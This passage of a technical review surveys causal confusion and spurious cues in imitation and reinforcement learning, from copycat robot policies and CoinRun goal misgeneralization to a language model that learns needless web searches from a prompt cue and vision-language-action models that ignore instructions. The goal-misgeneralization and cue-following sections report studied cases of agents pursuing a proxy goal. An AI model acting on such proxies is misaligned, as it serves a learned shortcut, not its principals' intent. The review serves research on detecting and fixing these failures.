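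They tested the method on four simulated robots, each with histories of two and four frames, and on a driving task with camera images. On a scale from 0 to 100, the driving score rose from 52.5 with plain behavior cloning to 72.9. The score for Walker2d with two frames rose from 53.0 to 79.8, but the score for Ant with four frames rose only from 64.4 to 64.6. In the same tests, Wen and colleagues' adversarial method scored below plain behavior cloning in four of the nine settings, which makes the earlier gains look less dependable.

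In the new method, a larger α removes more of the unwanted dependence but eventually makes the policy worse. Seo and colleagues chose α by running the policies and comparing their scores on the task. They leave open how to choose it from demonstrations alone.

### Hiding whole objects

Both filters require an engineer to know in advance that the previous action is the problem. In *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2021) studied the score displayed in Pong, a cue that was already part of the game. They trained one policy on the original images and another on images with the score masked, then tested each on both kinds of images.

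| Training images | Score when tested on original images | Score when tested on masked images |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 | −15.6 |
| Masked | 15.9 | 16.6 |

The policy trained with the displayed score depended on it heavily. The policy trained without it played better, even on images that showed it.

The OREO method masks parts of each image at random, so nobody has to choose what to mask. A network first learns to compress each image into a grid of codes from a fixed list of 512. Similar-looking parts, such as the paddles in Pong, tend to receive the same code. During training, OREO drops each code with probability 0.5, which removes every grid cell with that code from the policy's input. The policy has to predict the expert's action with different objects missing each time, so it cannot depend on any one of them. Ordinary dropout removes single units at random and may leave enough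 of an object visible for the policy to keep using it.

Park and colleagues tested OREO on 27 Atari games with the previous action printed on the image. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human 100%, OREO averaged 105.6%, compared with 73.2% for plain behavior cloning. Dropping random square blocks gave an average of 91.7%, so much of the gain did not require recognising objects. OREO was best in 15 games, but in Asterix it lowered the score from 292 to 181. De Haan and colleagues' method averaged 71.7% without interacting with the game. A method that tries to estimate each variable's causal contribution by balancing the others averaged −45.9%, worse than random play.

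In a driving simulator, OREO raised the success rate on routes with one turn from 43% to 70%, and on navigation among moving obstacles from 18% to 30%. It works only on images. With five demonstrations, it did no better than simpler forms of dropout, perhaps because learning the codes requires more data. OREO also does not identify which objects cause the expert's actions. It spreads the policy's reliance over all of them, so an irrelevant object may keep some influence.

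### When the expert knows more than the learner

In the brake-light example, the learner can see the pedestrian but relies on the brake light instead. Causal imitation researchers also study hidden confounders, variables that influence both the expert's actions and the learner's observations but are missing from the data. The methods described so far do not address these. Seo and colleagues, for instance, assume that the observation history contains all the information about the state that the expert used.

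Suppose the robot has to grip sealed crates that look alike, half of them heavy and half light. The expert knows which is which and chooses the right grip, firm or gentle, 90% of the time, independently at each step. The robot sees only the previous grips.

In the demonstrations, a firm grip means the crate is heavy with probability 0.9. After three firm grips, that probability is 0.9³/(0.9³ + 0.1³), or about 0.999. A policy that predicts the expert's next grip from past grips therefore becomes accurate after a few steps, even on held-out demonstrations. When the robot acts alone, its first grip is a guess that contains no information about the crate, but the policy still treats it as evidence. If the robot samples its actions from the learned probabilities, it will behave like an expert holding the wrong kind of crate for half of all crates, so only 50% of its grips will be right on average.

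The mistake is to treat the robot's own action as an observation of the expert's choice. In the demonstrations, P(heavy | firm grip) is 0.9, but P(heavy | do(firm grip)) is 0.5, where do() denotes an intervention. Ortega and colleagues (2021) call such errors "delusions" in the subtitle of *Shaking the Foundations*, a paper on sequence models.

Blocking information about past grips would stop the robot from repeating its first guess, but the robot would then guess again at every step and still be right only half the time. It needs evidence about the crate's weight, such as seeing the crate slip. Demonstrations contain few slips because the expert rarely grips a heavy crate too gently, but the robot would cause many more by acting itself. Seo and colleagues report that a 2022 paper by Swamy and colleagues showed that interaction with the environment is both necessary and sufficient to stop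 a policy from repeating past actions.

Decorrelating the observed features does not help either. Suppose the required force F equals the weight W, and the robot observes the crate's height H and colour C but not W. If an engineer reweights the demonstrations so that H and C are uncorrelated, with H standardised, least squares gives height the coefficient

b = Cov(H, F) = Cov(H, W).

This is nonzero as long as heavier crates stand lower. Balancing height against weight would make it zero, as in the example with two shelves, but that requires a record of W. Even if a reweighting happened to remove the dependence, the robot would have no information about the weight. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* reaches the same conclusion about reweighting observations.

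### Do modern policies use the past too little?

The work on copycats suggests that an imitator's actions depend too much on its earlier ones. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, report that the actions of diffusion policies, which are now common in robotics, depend too little on earlier ones. A diffusion policy starts from random numbers and removes noise step by step until it has a sequence of actions. It can therefore represent several ways of doing a task, whereas a regression policy trained with squared error tends to average them.

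Torne and colleagues used nearly the same measure as Wen and colleagues. They divided the error in predicting the expert's actions from its earlier actions by the same error for the policy. On three simulated manipulation tasks, regression policies had ratios above 1, like the earlier copycat policies. Diffusion policies had ratios far below 1, meaning their actions were harder to predict from earlier ones than the expert's were.

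Their remedy, past-token prediction, makes the policy output its past actions as well as its future ones, so it must retain information about the past actions. Wen and colleagues' adversary removes some of that information. The success rates for six simulated tasks, in per cent, are as follows.

| Task | Diffusion, no history | Diffusion, history | Diffusion, history and past-token prediction | Regression, no history | Regression, history |
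|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 67 | 59 | 62 | 64 | 31 |
| Square | 79 | 17 | 89 | 19 | 78 |
| Tool Hang | 51 | 0 | 75 | 14 | 40 |
| Transport | 60 | 0 | 67 | 48 | 51 |
| Long-horizon ALOHA | 28 | 20 | 98 | 43 | 100 |
| Long-horizon Square | 12 | 3 | 93 | 0 | 89 |

Adding history alone made the diffusion policies perform worse in every task. Adding past-token prediction as well made them perform better than they had without history in every task except Push-T. On four tasks with real robots, the average success rate was 70% with past-token prediction and 15% without history. The regression policies benefited from history in five of the six simulated tasks, including the three where their actions were more predictable than the expert's (a ratio above 1). Greater predictability therefore does not prove harmful copying.

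The ratio is an imperfect measure of how much a policy uses the past. If an expert's hand trembles and a regression policy learns the movement without the tremor, the policy's actions will be easier to predict than the expert's even if it doesn't copy past actions. A diffusion policy samples its actions at random and may switch between strategies, so its actions can be harder to predict even if it uses the history. A robot that is failing at its task may also move erratically. Torne and colleagues' low ratios show that the diffusion policies' actions were less consistent over time than the expert's, but only suggest why. A ratio of 1 is not a reliable target either, because Wen and colleagues' remedy raised rewards in Reacher and Walker2d even though the actions became less predictable than the expert's.

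This finding may not be general. In a later study, *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained close to 200 policies with different network designs, history lengths and amounts of data. The transformer design that Torne and colleagues had used performed badly with long histories, even after changes meant to help it. Another design, which combines a convolutional network with an attention mechanism, often worked well with long histories and no special training method. In one task, where a robot had to push a block to the centre of a table and then back to its starting position, policies with long histories did poorly when trained on 24 demonstrations and acceptably when trained on 48.

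These policies already predicted their past actions, because the original diffusion policy code does so by default, yet some of them failed. Agarwal and colleagues also found that part of the benefit reported by Torne and colleagues came from training the image encoder on short histories and then freezing it, rather than from past-token prediction. There were exceptions, and each success rate comes from a single training run. Past-token prediction can help, but the poor results without it do not show that diffusion policies in general underuse past information.

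Agarwal and colleagues found a known symptom of causal confusion in a diffusion policy. In the Square task with 50 demonstrations and a third network design, longer histories lowered the error on held-out demonstrations but also lowered the success rate. They interpret this as covariate shift, and note that nobody has yet rigorously established how much causal confusion affects diffusion policies.

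The two sets of results are compatible because the past plays different roles in different tasks. Wen and colleagues' robots needed the history to estimate velocity. Once a robot knows its position and velocity, its previous action adds little useful information. In the block task, only the history records where the block started, so a policy without it has to guess where to return the block. Past actions are therefore mainly a spurious cue in the walking tasks but can help reveal the current stage and goal in the block task. The type of policy also matters, because averaging makes actions smoother and sampling can make them inconsistent.

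A more direct test than the ratio would keep the present observation fixed and change the history. When a traffic light has just turned green, a car should accelerate whether it has been braking for one second or thirty. But when the block is at the centre of the table, the robot's next push should change if earlier frames show the block arriving from the other side.

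## Why reward and exploration do not remove the problem in reinforcement learning

An imitator can learn to wait for the brake light before braking because an expert did all the braking in its training data. A car that learned by reward would have to brake for itself. If it waited for the light, it would hit the pedestrian and lose reward, and training would push it towards another rule. Similarly, it seems that an agent relying on any wrong cue will sooner or later act badly, receive a low reward and change its policy.

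This reasoning works for the brake light because the agent's own actions switch the light on and off. For other cues, it holds only if training includes situations in which the cue does not match the right action, and the agent earns less reward by following the cue in those situations.

### Trying every force does not move a crate

Suppose the grasping robot learns by trial and error, with a reward of 1 for holding an object safely and 0 for dropping or crushing it. Exploration means trying actions other than the one that currently looks best. The robot can try every force on every crate, so it no longer needs an expert to find the right one. What it maximises is

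J(π) = E[r(W, π(W, H))],

where r is the reward for applying the force π(W, H) to an object of weight W at height H. The average runs over the crates in the warehouse, and no choice of force changes which weights occur at which heights. If H = −W for every crate, reward cannot separate weight from height any better than behavior cloning could.

A robot that could also carry crates between shelves could break the correlation, but ordinary exploration would rarely do so. If putting a heavy crate on the top shelf takes 20 correct moves in a row, with four options for each move, choosing at random succeeds about once in a trillion attempts. The reward does not encourage such attempts unless an engineer designs the exploration to break correlations.

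Learning can also make informative situations rarer. Suppose 2% of the crates are heavy and on high shelves, and the robot chooses which crate to lift next. At first it chooses at random and keeps dropping these crates. It then learns to avoid them, which prevents the failures without correcting its grip. If it still chooses at random 5% of the time, these crates make up only 0.1% of its attempts.

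Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) note in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that when an agent learns from its own experience, updating its policy changes the training distribution. But none of their experiments isolates this effect, and in their best-known example the correlation was perfect before training began.

### The coin at the end of the level

That example uses CoinRun, a simple platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). In the original design, a character starts at the far left of a level and a coin lies at the far right, with obstacles in between. Only the coin gives reward. A level ends when the character dies or takes the coin, or after 1,000 time steps.

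Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random accessible place. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but acts as if it were maximising a different reward. The training levels varied widely in layout, but "go right" and "go to the coin" earned the same reward in all of them, however the agent explored.

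A raw success rate can make this failure look like partial success. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a baseline that only cycled through moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50%. The small difference may reflect only the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin randomly in some of the training levels. Doing so in just 2% of levels made the agents miss the coin much less often in the test, and larger shares reduced the failure further. The incentive from 2% of levels seems weak, since a policy that ran right and hit the coin by chance in 55.5% of those levels would miss fewer than 1% of all coins in training. But these levels may affect training more than their number suggests, because an agent that runs past the coin and waits at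 the wall until time runs out spends 1,000 steps in the level, as many as in ten successful runs of 100 steps.

Exceptions can help even if they cover only part of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level also found coins elsewhere. But a similar change was less effective in a maze where the agent had to find cheese. Langosco and colleagues first kept the cheese in the upper right corner, and the agent learned to go there regardless of where the cheese was. They then placed it at random within a progressively larger region around that corner. Performance on fully random mazes improved, but the agent kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large.

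In another maze, a yellow diagonal line marked the goal and appeared in random places, so location was no longer a useful cue. Colour and shape still always occurred together, and the agent could not recolour a line, so training gave it no evidence about which of the two marked the goal. When tested with a red line and a yellow gem, the agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 cases.

These agents' policies also learn from reward indirectly, through the predictions of a second network, the critic, which learns to predict future reward. In CoinRun, the critic predicted much higher reward at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The policy had learned a different rule from the critic's, because when Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent walked through it all 114 times it reached it, although the critic's prediction was highest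 just before the wall.

### Following the opponent's paddle in Pong

In CoinRun, the agent cannot move the coin. In Pong, it influences both the opponent's paddle (the cue) and the ball (the relevant feature), yet the two remain correlated. The built-in opponent is programmed to move its paddle to match the ball's height with a small delay, wherever the agent sends the ball. The paddle and ball are at clearly different heights when the opponent misses, but by then the agent has won the point and its own position no longer matters.

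Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured a correlation above 0.99 between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. They noticed it because they had trained agents whose decisions people can read. These agents receive a list of objects with their positions and other properties, compute relations such as distances, and choose an action with a decision tree. The tree that the researchers inspected used the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. One reason may be that the ball flickers on screen, which makes the paddle the steadier signal. The robot with the noisy scale relied on height for a similar reason.

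To test this, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent's paddle invisible but left it in play. The readable agents and ordinary image networks both fell to the level of random play. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect a network's output, had marked the ball and both paddles. That looks sensible for a Pong player, so the maps had not revealed the problem. They can show that an object matters to the network, but not what the network uses it for.

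Hiding a paddle also produces an unfamiliar image, so the collapse alone does not prove that the image networks tracked the paddle. A second modified game avoids this problem by keeping every object visible. It breaks the correlation by making the opponent stop moving after it returns the ball. Delfosse and colleagues count the results from both versions as evidence against relying on importance maps.

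Removing the opponent from the list of objects and retraining solved the problem. The new agents could play both the normal game and the version with the invisible paddle, because steep shots win points even if the agent cannot see the opponent. This fix works only if someone knows which object to remove and the agent can do without it. A more detailed reward would not have solved the problem instead. For example, an agent given a bonus for staying level with the ball would get almost as much of it by staying level with the opponent's paddle.

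### Driving and manipulation with reversed correlations

Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing is not Believing*, built eight simulated tasks around correlations that the agent does not control. Their main example is a car that meets heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night. The pattern comes from human activity, which the car neither observes nor affects.

In their formulation, a hidden confounder c_t influences each component i of the next state,

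s^i_{t+1} ~ P^i(· | s_t, a_t, c_t), with c_t ~ P^c,

but does not influence the reward directly. The agent should then maximise its expected total reward under the worst distribution of c_t within a chosen distance σ of the training distribution P^c. Ordinary robust reinforcement learning instead allows small changes of any kind in how states follow each other. Making those changes large enough to include heavy traffic at night would also include many situations that never occur, and the policy would become too cautious.

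Ding and colleagues prove that the best policy under their formulation can earn at least T/8 more reward in the worst case than the ordinary robust policy, over T steps with a reward of at most 1 each. The proof constructs problems with this gap, using a confounder with two values and a sufficiently large σ, so it does not show how often such problems arise in practice.

Their algorithm, RSC-SAC, does not know the confounder, so it imitates its effect on stored data in three steps:

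1. It picks one component of a recorded state at random and replaces its value with the value from another recorded state. It prefers a state that differs strongly in this component and little in the others.
2. A learned model predicts the reward and the next state for the altered state. A penalty encourages the model to use few inputs.
3. The policy trains on a mixture of original and altered data with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that also rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied.

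For the warehouse, this would mean taking a record of a heavy crate on the floor and changing its height to that of the top shelf.

The table below gives rewards after Ding and colleagues reversed or otherwise changed the training pattern. A score of 1 equals the reward standard SAC earned under training conditions. To reduce causal confusion, the method in the middle column of scores favours transitions about which it is uncertain.

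| Task | Pattern in training | Standard SAC | Sampling of uncertain transitions | RSC-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Heavy traffic by day, none in the evening | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| CarType | Slow trucks, fast motorcycles | 0.63 | 0.77 | 1.03 |
| Crossing | Pedestrians cross only on green | 0.81 | 0.83 | 1.04 |
| Behavior | The other car always accelerates | 0.13 | 0.14 | 1.02 |
| Lift | Green cube on the left, red on the right | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.98 |
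| Wipe | The angle of the dirt matches the side of the cube | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Stack | Cube and plate on the same side | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.77 |
| Door | Low handle on near doors, high on far ones | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.61 |

Standard SAC collected its own experience and still lost between a fifth and nine tenths of its reward. Favouring uncertain transitions helped noticeably only in CarType, because choosing among the available transitions cannot supply a combination that the environment never produces. The loss of early exploratory data cannot explain the failures in Brightness and Behavior either, because the replay buffer in those tasks could hold as many transitions as there were training steps.

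But the low scores do not all have the same cause. In Lift, the colour of the cube is irrelevant, so a failure after the colours change sides suggests that the policy used colour. In Stack, the positions of the cube and the plate both matter. A policy that has only stacked objects on one side of the table may fail because it has never practised carrying a cube across it, even if it doesn't rely on a spurious cue. Ding and colleagues found that a penalty on the number of inputs helped standard SAC when a relevant feature was correlated with an irrelevant one, but not when both features were relevant.

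RSC-SAC performed well when between 20% and 70% of the training data was altered. With 1% altered it was no more robust than SAC, and above 80% it performed badly even under training conditions. Its predictions for altered states also come from a model trained on the correlated data. If H = −W exactly, a model with few inputs could equally keep height and drop weight. Colour in Lift is an easier case, because it reveals only which half of the table the cube is on, while the robot needs the exact position. The policies in these tests received short lists of numbers, whereas Dunion and colleagues use images in their control tasks with correlated colours.

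### Needless searches by a language model

Sometimes the agent could easily choose the right action, but the reward does little to encourage it. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to answer questions using web search and a Python interpreter. The training set contained 500 factual questions, which usually benefit from a search, and 500 mathematics problems. The model received a reward only for a correct final answer.

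In each run, Yang and colleagues added a cue to every training question of one kind. One cue was a label that looked like an entry in a web index, and another was an instruction to put the final answer between tags. They then gave the trained model new mathematics problems with and without the cue and compared how often it searched. The model trained with the web-index label on factual questions had a search rate on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, of 40.1% when the label was present and 0.9% when it was absent. For a model trained on the same questions without the label, the difference was 1.4 percentage points.

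The needless searches hardly showed in the model's accuracy, which was 83.0% with the label and 84.4% without it. The model can search, ignore the result and still solve the problem. Even if training had included mathematics problems with the label, a needless search would often not have lowered the reward.

Yang and colleagues varied the strength of the correlation for the answer-tag instruction. The table shows how many percentage points the instruction added to the search rate on two sets of mathematics problems.

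| Share of training questions with the cue that were paired with search | Added searches, DeepMath | Added searches, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The effect is clear at 80% and above and almost absent at 70% and below. But each row comes from a single 30-step training run, with one cue and one fairly small model. The slight rise from 70% to 50% suggests that runs differ by a few points for other reasons. Yang and colleagues leave open whether the threshold holds for other cues and longer training.

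A perfect correlation between a cue and a tool was not always enough to cause needless tool use either. When cues resembling computer code accompanied the mathematics problems, they caused almost no needless use of Python on factual questions from the same source as the training data. During training, accuracy on factual questions had risen from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on mathematics had stayed between 45% and 50%. Yang and colleagues infer that the model associates a cue with a tool only after it has learned to use that tool well. This inference rests on one comparison between two tools, which may differ in other ways. The cue's meaning also mattered, because cues resembling code added at most 3.5 points to the search rate when they accompanied the factual questions.

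Changing the reward did help here. Yang and colleagues had another language model judge whether each tool call was necessary, and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary one. The cue then changed the search rate by at most 0.3 points. They report these results only for mathematics, where the right number of searches is close to zero, so it is unclear whether the model still searched when it needed to.

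### Image ratings that follow the prompt

In *Of Chains and Gains*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a case where following the cue increases the reward. They trained a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, to rate image quality, and rewarded ratings close to the average human rating. The model can try different ratings and reasoning before it answers, but it cannot change the image or the prompt.

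Each prompt contained one of two versions of a cue. In correlated training, about 90% of cases paired one version with highly rated images and the other with poorly rated images. In the control runs, Li and colleagues shuffled the cues across the same images. They then tested both models with the cues aligned as in correlated training, reversed or removed. The scores are rank correlations with human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. The last column shows how much the correlated model's average rating changed when only the cue changed.

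| Cue | Correlated, aligned test | Correlated, reversed test | Correlated, cue removed | Control, all tests | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter A or B | 0.843 | 0.799 | 0.821 | 0.818–0.819 | 0.11 |
| Good or bad source | 0.881 | −0.027 | 0.781 | 0.819–0.823 | 1.36 |
| Suggested rating of 4.5 or 1.5 | 0.878 | −0.011 | 0.760 | 0.814–0.820 | 1.37 |
| Long or short irrelevant text | 0.891 | 0.594 | 0.827 | 0.822–0.825 | 0.59 |

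In the aligned test, every correlated model did better than its control, so using the cue increased reward. As with the robot's noisy scale, there is no reason to expect more training on such data to remove the reliance. When the cue was reversed, every correlated model did worse than its control, and the models with a stated source or rating lost all useful agreement with people. These two models also did worse than their controls when the cue was absent, which suggests they had learned less about the images.

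The control runs show that training with reward can remove a model's reliance on a wrong cue if the data break the correlation. Before training, the model already followed the suggested rating, and changing the suggestion from 1.5 to 4.5 raised the model's average rating by 0.82 points. After training with shuffled suggestions, but with the same images and reward as in correlated training, the same change made a difference of less than 0.01 points.

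### How strong must the correlation be?

These experiments do not show a single threshold. Exceptions in 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure in CoinRun, but the tool-using model still searched needlessly when 20% of the training questions with the cue were exceptions. In the image task, cues with the same 90% correlation changed ratings by 0.11 to 1.37 points.

The percentages also leave out how much the exceptions matter to the reward. Let q be the share of training situations that are exceptions, L the average reward that a policy loses by following the cue in them, and G the average reward that it gains by following the cue elsewhere. Following the cue then changes the expected reward by

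(1 − q)G − qL.

In CoinRun, G is zero for an agent that can see the coin and reach it, and L can be the entire reward, so even a small q lowers the expected reward of running to the wall. In the image task, G is positive because the model's own judgement is imperfect, and exceptions in 10% of cases were too few to outweigh it. In the tool-use task, G and L are both close to zero, so the reward barely favours either rule and the outcome depends on the training procedure.

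This calculation does not explain why the needless searches disappeared between 80% and 70%. Finding out would take several runs at each level, and a comparison between runs where a needless search reduces reward and runs where it does not. Li and colleagues tested only one level of correlation, so their results cannot confirm or rule out such a threshold.

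## How viewpoint and background become cues in large robot datasets

Li and colleagues deliberately built the correlation between prompts and ratings into their training data, but large robot datasets can acquire correlations that nobody planned, because engineers assemble them from many small collections. Suppose warehouse A stores only heavy crates, on shelves below one metre, and warehouse B stores only light cartons, on shelves above one metre. Within each warehouse, staff choose shelves at random, so height carries no information about weight. Once an engineer pools equal amounts of data from both, an object's height indicates its warehouse, and therefore roughly how heavy it is. If the warehouses' average weights differ by ΔW and their average heights by ΔH, the covariance between weight and height is ΔW·ΔH/4 in the pooled data, but zero within each warehouse.

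Camera positions can have the same effect. If each laboratory films its own tasks from its own viewpoint, the viewpoint identifies the laboratory and narrows down the possible tasks, so a policy can rely less on its instructions.

This matters most for vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. They build on a network pretrained on images and text, called the backbone, and many add a separate network, called the action expert, to produce the actions.

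*APT* (2026) shows how little such a model may lose by ignoring the instruction. Let v be the image, ℓ the instruction and a the action, and let H denote entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Then

0 ≤ H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

If a policy is trained to maximise the probability of the expert's actions, hiding the instruction raises the lowest possible training loss by at most the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the image is known. If two instructions are equally common and the viewpoint predicts the right one 99% of the time, that uncertainty is about 0.08 bits. A policy that ignores the instruction can therefore come close to the lowest possible loss, but the bound does not prove that training will produce such a policy.

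### How fragmented the datasets are

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, studied Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of over a million robot episodes. They asked three policies trained on it to put a spoon on a towel in a simulator. All three consistently went to pick up a Coke can instead, a task found only in a different part of the collection.

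To find out why, they analysed 27 of its sub-datasets. Pretrained vision networks turned the first image of each episode into a list of numbers, which they scaled to length 1. They define the diversity of a sub-dataset as

1 / E[exp(−t‖x − y‖²)],

where x and y are the lists for two randomly chosen episodes, and t sets how close two images must be to count as similar. If all the images are identical, the diversity is 1. At t = 20, a pair at distance 0.1 adds 0.82 to the average and a pair at distance 0.5 adds only 0.007. Disparity uses the same formula with x and y from different sub-datasets. The ratio of disparity to diversity measures fragmentation, and it is high when the sub-datasets form tight clusters that do not overlap.

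Every sub-dataset was far less diverse than the image datasets used to train vision models. Even DROID, a newer robot dataset, fell short by several orders of magnitude, although the exponential in the formula magnifies differences in distance. *DROID* (2024) reports 564 scenes in 52 buildings, compared with about 300 scenes in all of Open X-Embodiment at the time. Images from different sub-datasets were seldom very different, since most show a robot at an indoor table, but they were seldom nearly identical either. Of 182,158 tasks, only 165 occurred in more than one sub-dataset.

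Some sub-datasets were fragmented internally too. In one from Berkeley, human activity changed the background when the task changed, so the background became a cue to the task. In another, Language Table, occasional lighting changes split the images into separate clusters, but the lighting did not become a cue because it changed independently of the task.

### From fragmentation to dependence

Xing and colleagues connect these measurements to spurious cues with a simple model. Let u be a relevant factor, such as the task, and v an irrelevant one, such as the viewpoint. Two sub-datasets of equal size each have their own distributions of u and v, and within each the two factors are independent. The dependence in the pooled data is the normalised mutual information 2I(u, v)/(H(u) + H(v)), which is 0 for independent factors and 1 when each determines the other. If the sub-datasets have no tasks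 and no viewpoints in common, it equals

4 / (C + 4),

where C is the sum of the entropies of u and v within the two sub-datasets, in bits. With one task and one viewpoint in each, C is 0 and the dependence is 1. With eight equally common tasks and eight equally common viewpoints in each, C is 12 and the dependence falls to 0.25.

However, only the denominator changes. The mutual information stays at exactly one bit, because the viewpoint always reveals which sub-dataset an episode comes from. Adding tasks weakens the shortcut, because a policy that relies on viewpoint must still choose among eight tasks. Adding only viewpoints lowers the measure without weakening the shortcut. With one task and eight viewpoints per sub-dataset, the measure falls to 0.4, but every viewpoint still identifies its task with certainty. If more varied viewpoints help in that case, it must be because of how networks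 learn.

For sub-datasets that overlap, Xing and colleagues give the upper bound

(4 − S) / (C + 4 − S).

Here S is the sum, over both factors and both sub-datasets, of the share of episodes whose value for that factor also occurs in the other sub-dataset. When both laboratories use all the same tasks and viewpoints, S is 4 and the bound is 0. Suppose laboratory A films from the left in 90% of its episodes and picks up a spoon in 90%, while laboratory B films from the right in 90% and picks up a can in 90%. S is still 4, because both laboratories use both viewpoints and both tasks. In the pooled data, however, 82% of the episodes filmed from the left show the spoon task, and the normalised mutual information is about 0.32. The proof works if both laboratories use each shared value equally often, but the proposition does not state this condition. Sharing tasks and viewpoints therefore does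 not remove the correlation if the laboratories use them in very different proportions.

The distance between sub-datasets may also matter. In a linear model that starts from zero, moving the sub-datasets' viewpoints t times as far apart makes the first training step change the weight on viewpoint by about t times as much. Recording the robot's heights in smaller units had the same effect in the engineer's case. In Open X-Embodiment, images differ more between sub-datasets than instructions do, and Xing and colleagues suggest that this is why policies follow the image rather than the instruction.

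### Swapping the viewpoints

Xing and colleagues tested the account on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm manipulates household objects. The arm had to put a bowl on a plate, and each task had its own instruction and starting position for the bowl. One sub-dataset paired some positions with one range of viewpoints, and the other paired the remaining positions with another range. At test time, they swapped the viewpoints. People watched the videos and scored each trial 1 if the robot clearly performed the task paired with that viewpoint in training, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous and 0 otherwise, and the average of these scores is called the shortcut degree.

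Xing and colleagues trained a diffusion policy without language input, a small VLA called MiniVLA, and π0, a VLA pretrained on large robot datasets. When the viewpoint ranges were narrow and far apart, all three policies relied completely on the viewpoint and never succeeded in the test. Widening the ranges or moving them closer together reduced this reliance and eventually led to some successes. Widening a range around a fixed centre also brings it closer to the other range, so this result does not isolate the effect of variety. More bowl positions per sub-dataset helped the two VLAs but not the policy without language. The viewpoints were chosen to find where each policy's behaviour changed, so the experiment shows that the effect exists but not how often real datasets cross that point.

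More variety can also make matters worse. MiniVLA's success in the swapped test dropped to zero when the number of viewpoints rose from 2 to 10, one for each of the ten tasks. A viewpoint provides one bit of information about the task when it covers five of the tasks, and log₂10, or about 3.3 bits, when it covers only one.

In an experiment on a real arm, π0 was fine-tuned with 20 demonstrations of moving a tissue bag, all filmed from the left, and 20 of moving a snack bag, all filmed from the right. Both bags were on the table every time. With the viewpoints swapped, the fine-tuned policy had a shortcut degree of 0.6 and a success rate of 20%. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both sides, reduced the shortcut degree to 0 and raised the success rate to 75%.

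The combinations missing from the original data were still missing after the third object was added, so the robot never saw the tissue bag task from the right. A policy could have fitted all the data by using the instruction for the third object and viewpoint for the other two. But a policy that ignored the instruction entirely could no longer fit the data, and using the instruction every time was apparently easier to learn than an exception. No run added the same number of demonstrations of the original pairs instead, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the third object from that of more data.

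When new recordings are too expensive, engineers can alter existing ones. Xing and colleagues used an image-generating model to redraw every frame from the other camera's position, which lowered the shortcut degree on the real arm from 0.6 to 0.15 and raised success to 55%. In another experiment, they cut the target object out of each image, filled in the background, pasted a different object in its place, and put the original elsewhere as a distraction. This lowered the shortcut degree from 0.8 to 0.25 on the real arm, but only from 1.0 to 0.68 in simulation. They did not test either method on a dataset the size of Open X-Embodiment, or identify which cues policies use when trained on all of Open X-Embodiment.

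Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, found the same weakness in published models that others had fine-tuned on LIBERO. Without any instruction, OpenVLA-OFT still completed 69.1% of tasks, compared with 97.1% with instructions, and π0.5, the successor of π0, completed 51.7%. In the one group of tasks where the scene stays the same and only the instruction identifies the goal, both fell to about 10%. In the other groups the scene reveals the task, so success without language is not in itself a fault. But when Fang and colleagues gave π0.5 new instructions in familiar scenes, it performed the old task in 60.9% of trials and the new one in only 13.2%.

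### Comparing predictions with and without the object

One response leaves the trained policy as it is and corrects its output. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models*, run the policy twice at each step, once on the camera image o and once on a copy ô from which software has erased the target object. They then choose actions from

π*(a | o, ℓ) ∝ π(a | o, ℓ) · [π(a | o, ℓ) / π(a | ô, ℓ)]^α.

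Suppose the policy gives a probability of 0.6 to reaching for a familiar spot and 0.4 to reaching for the object. Erasing the object changes these to 0.8 and 0.2. At α = 1, the corrected probabilities are 0.36 and 0.64, so the robot is more likely to reach for the object. Diffusion policies do not output probabilities, so Wu and colleagues estimate them from 24 sampled actions.

In SIMPLER, a simulator modelled on real robot set-ups, average success over nine tasks rose from 16.8% to 25.3% for OpenVLA, from 13.8% to 17.9% for Octo and from 63.9% to 69.6% for π0. Success fell on some tasks, such as closing a drawer, where Octo's rate dropped from 31% to 21%. On six real tasks, π0's average success rate roughly doubled, but it took 24% longer to complete a task. Some of the initial rates were very low, and in cube stacking π0 went from one success in 20 trials to two.

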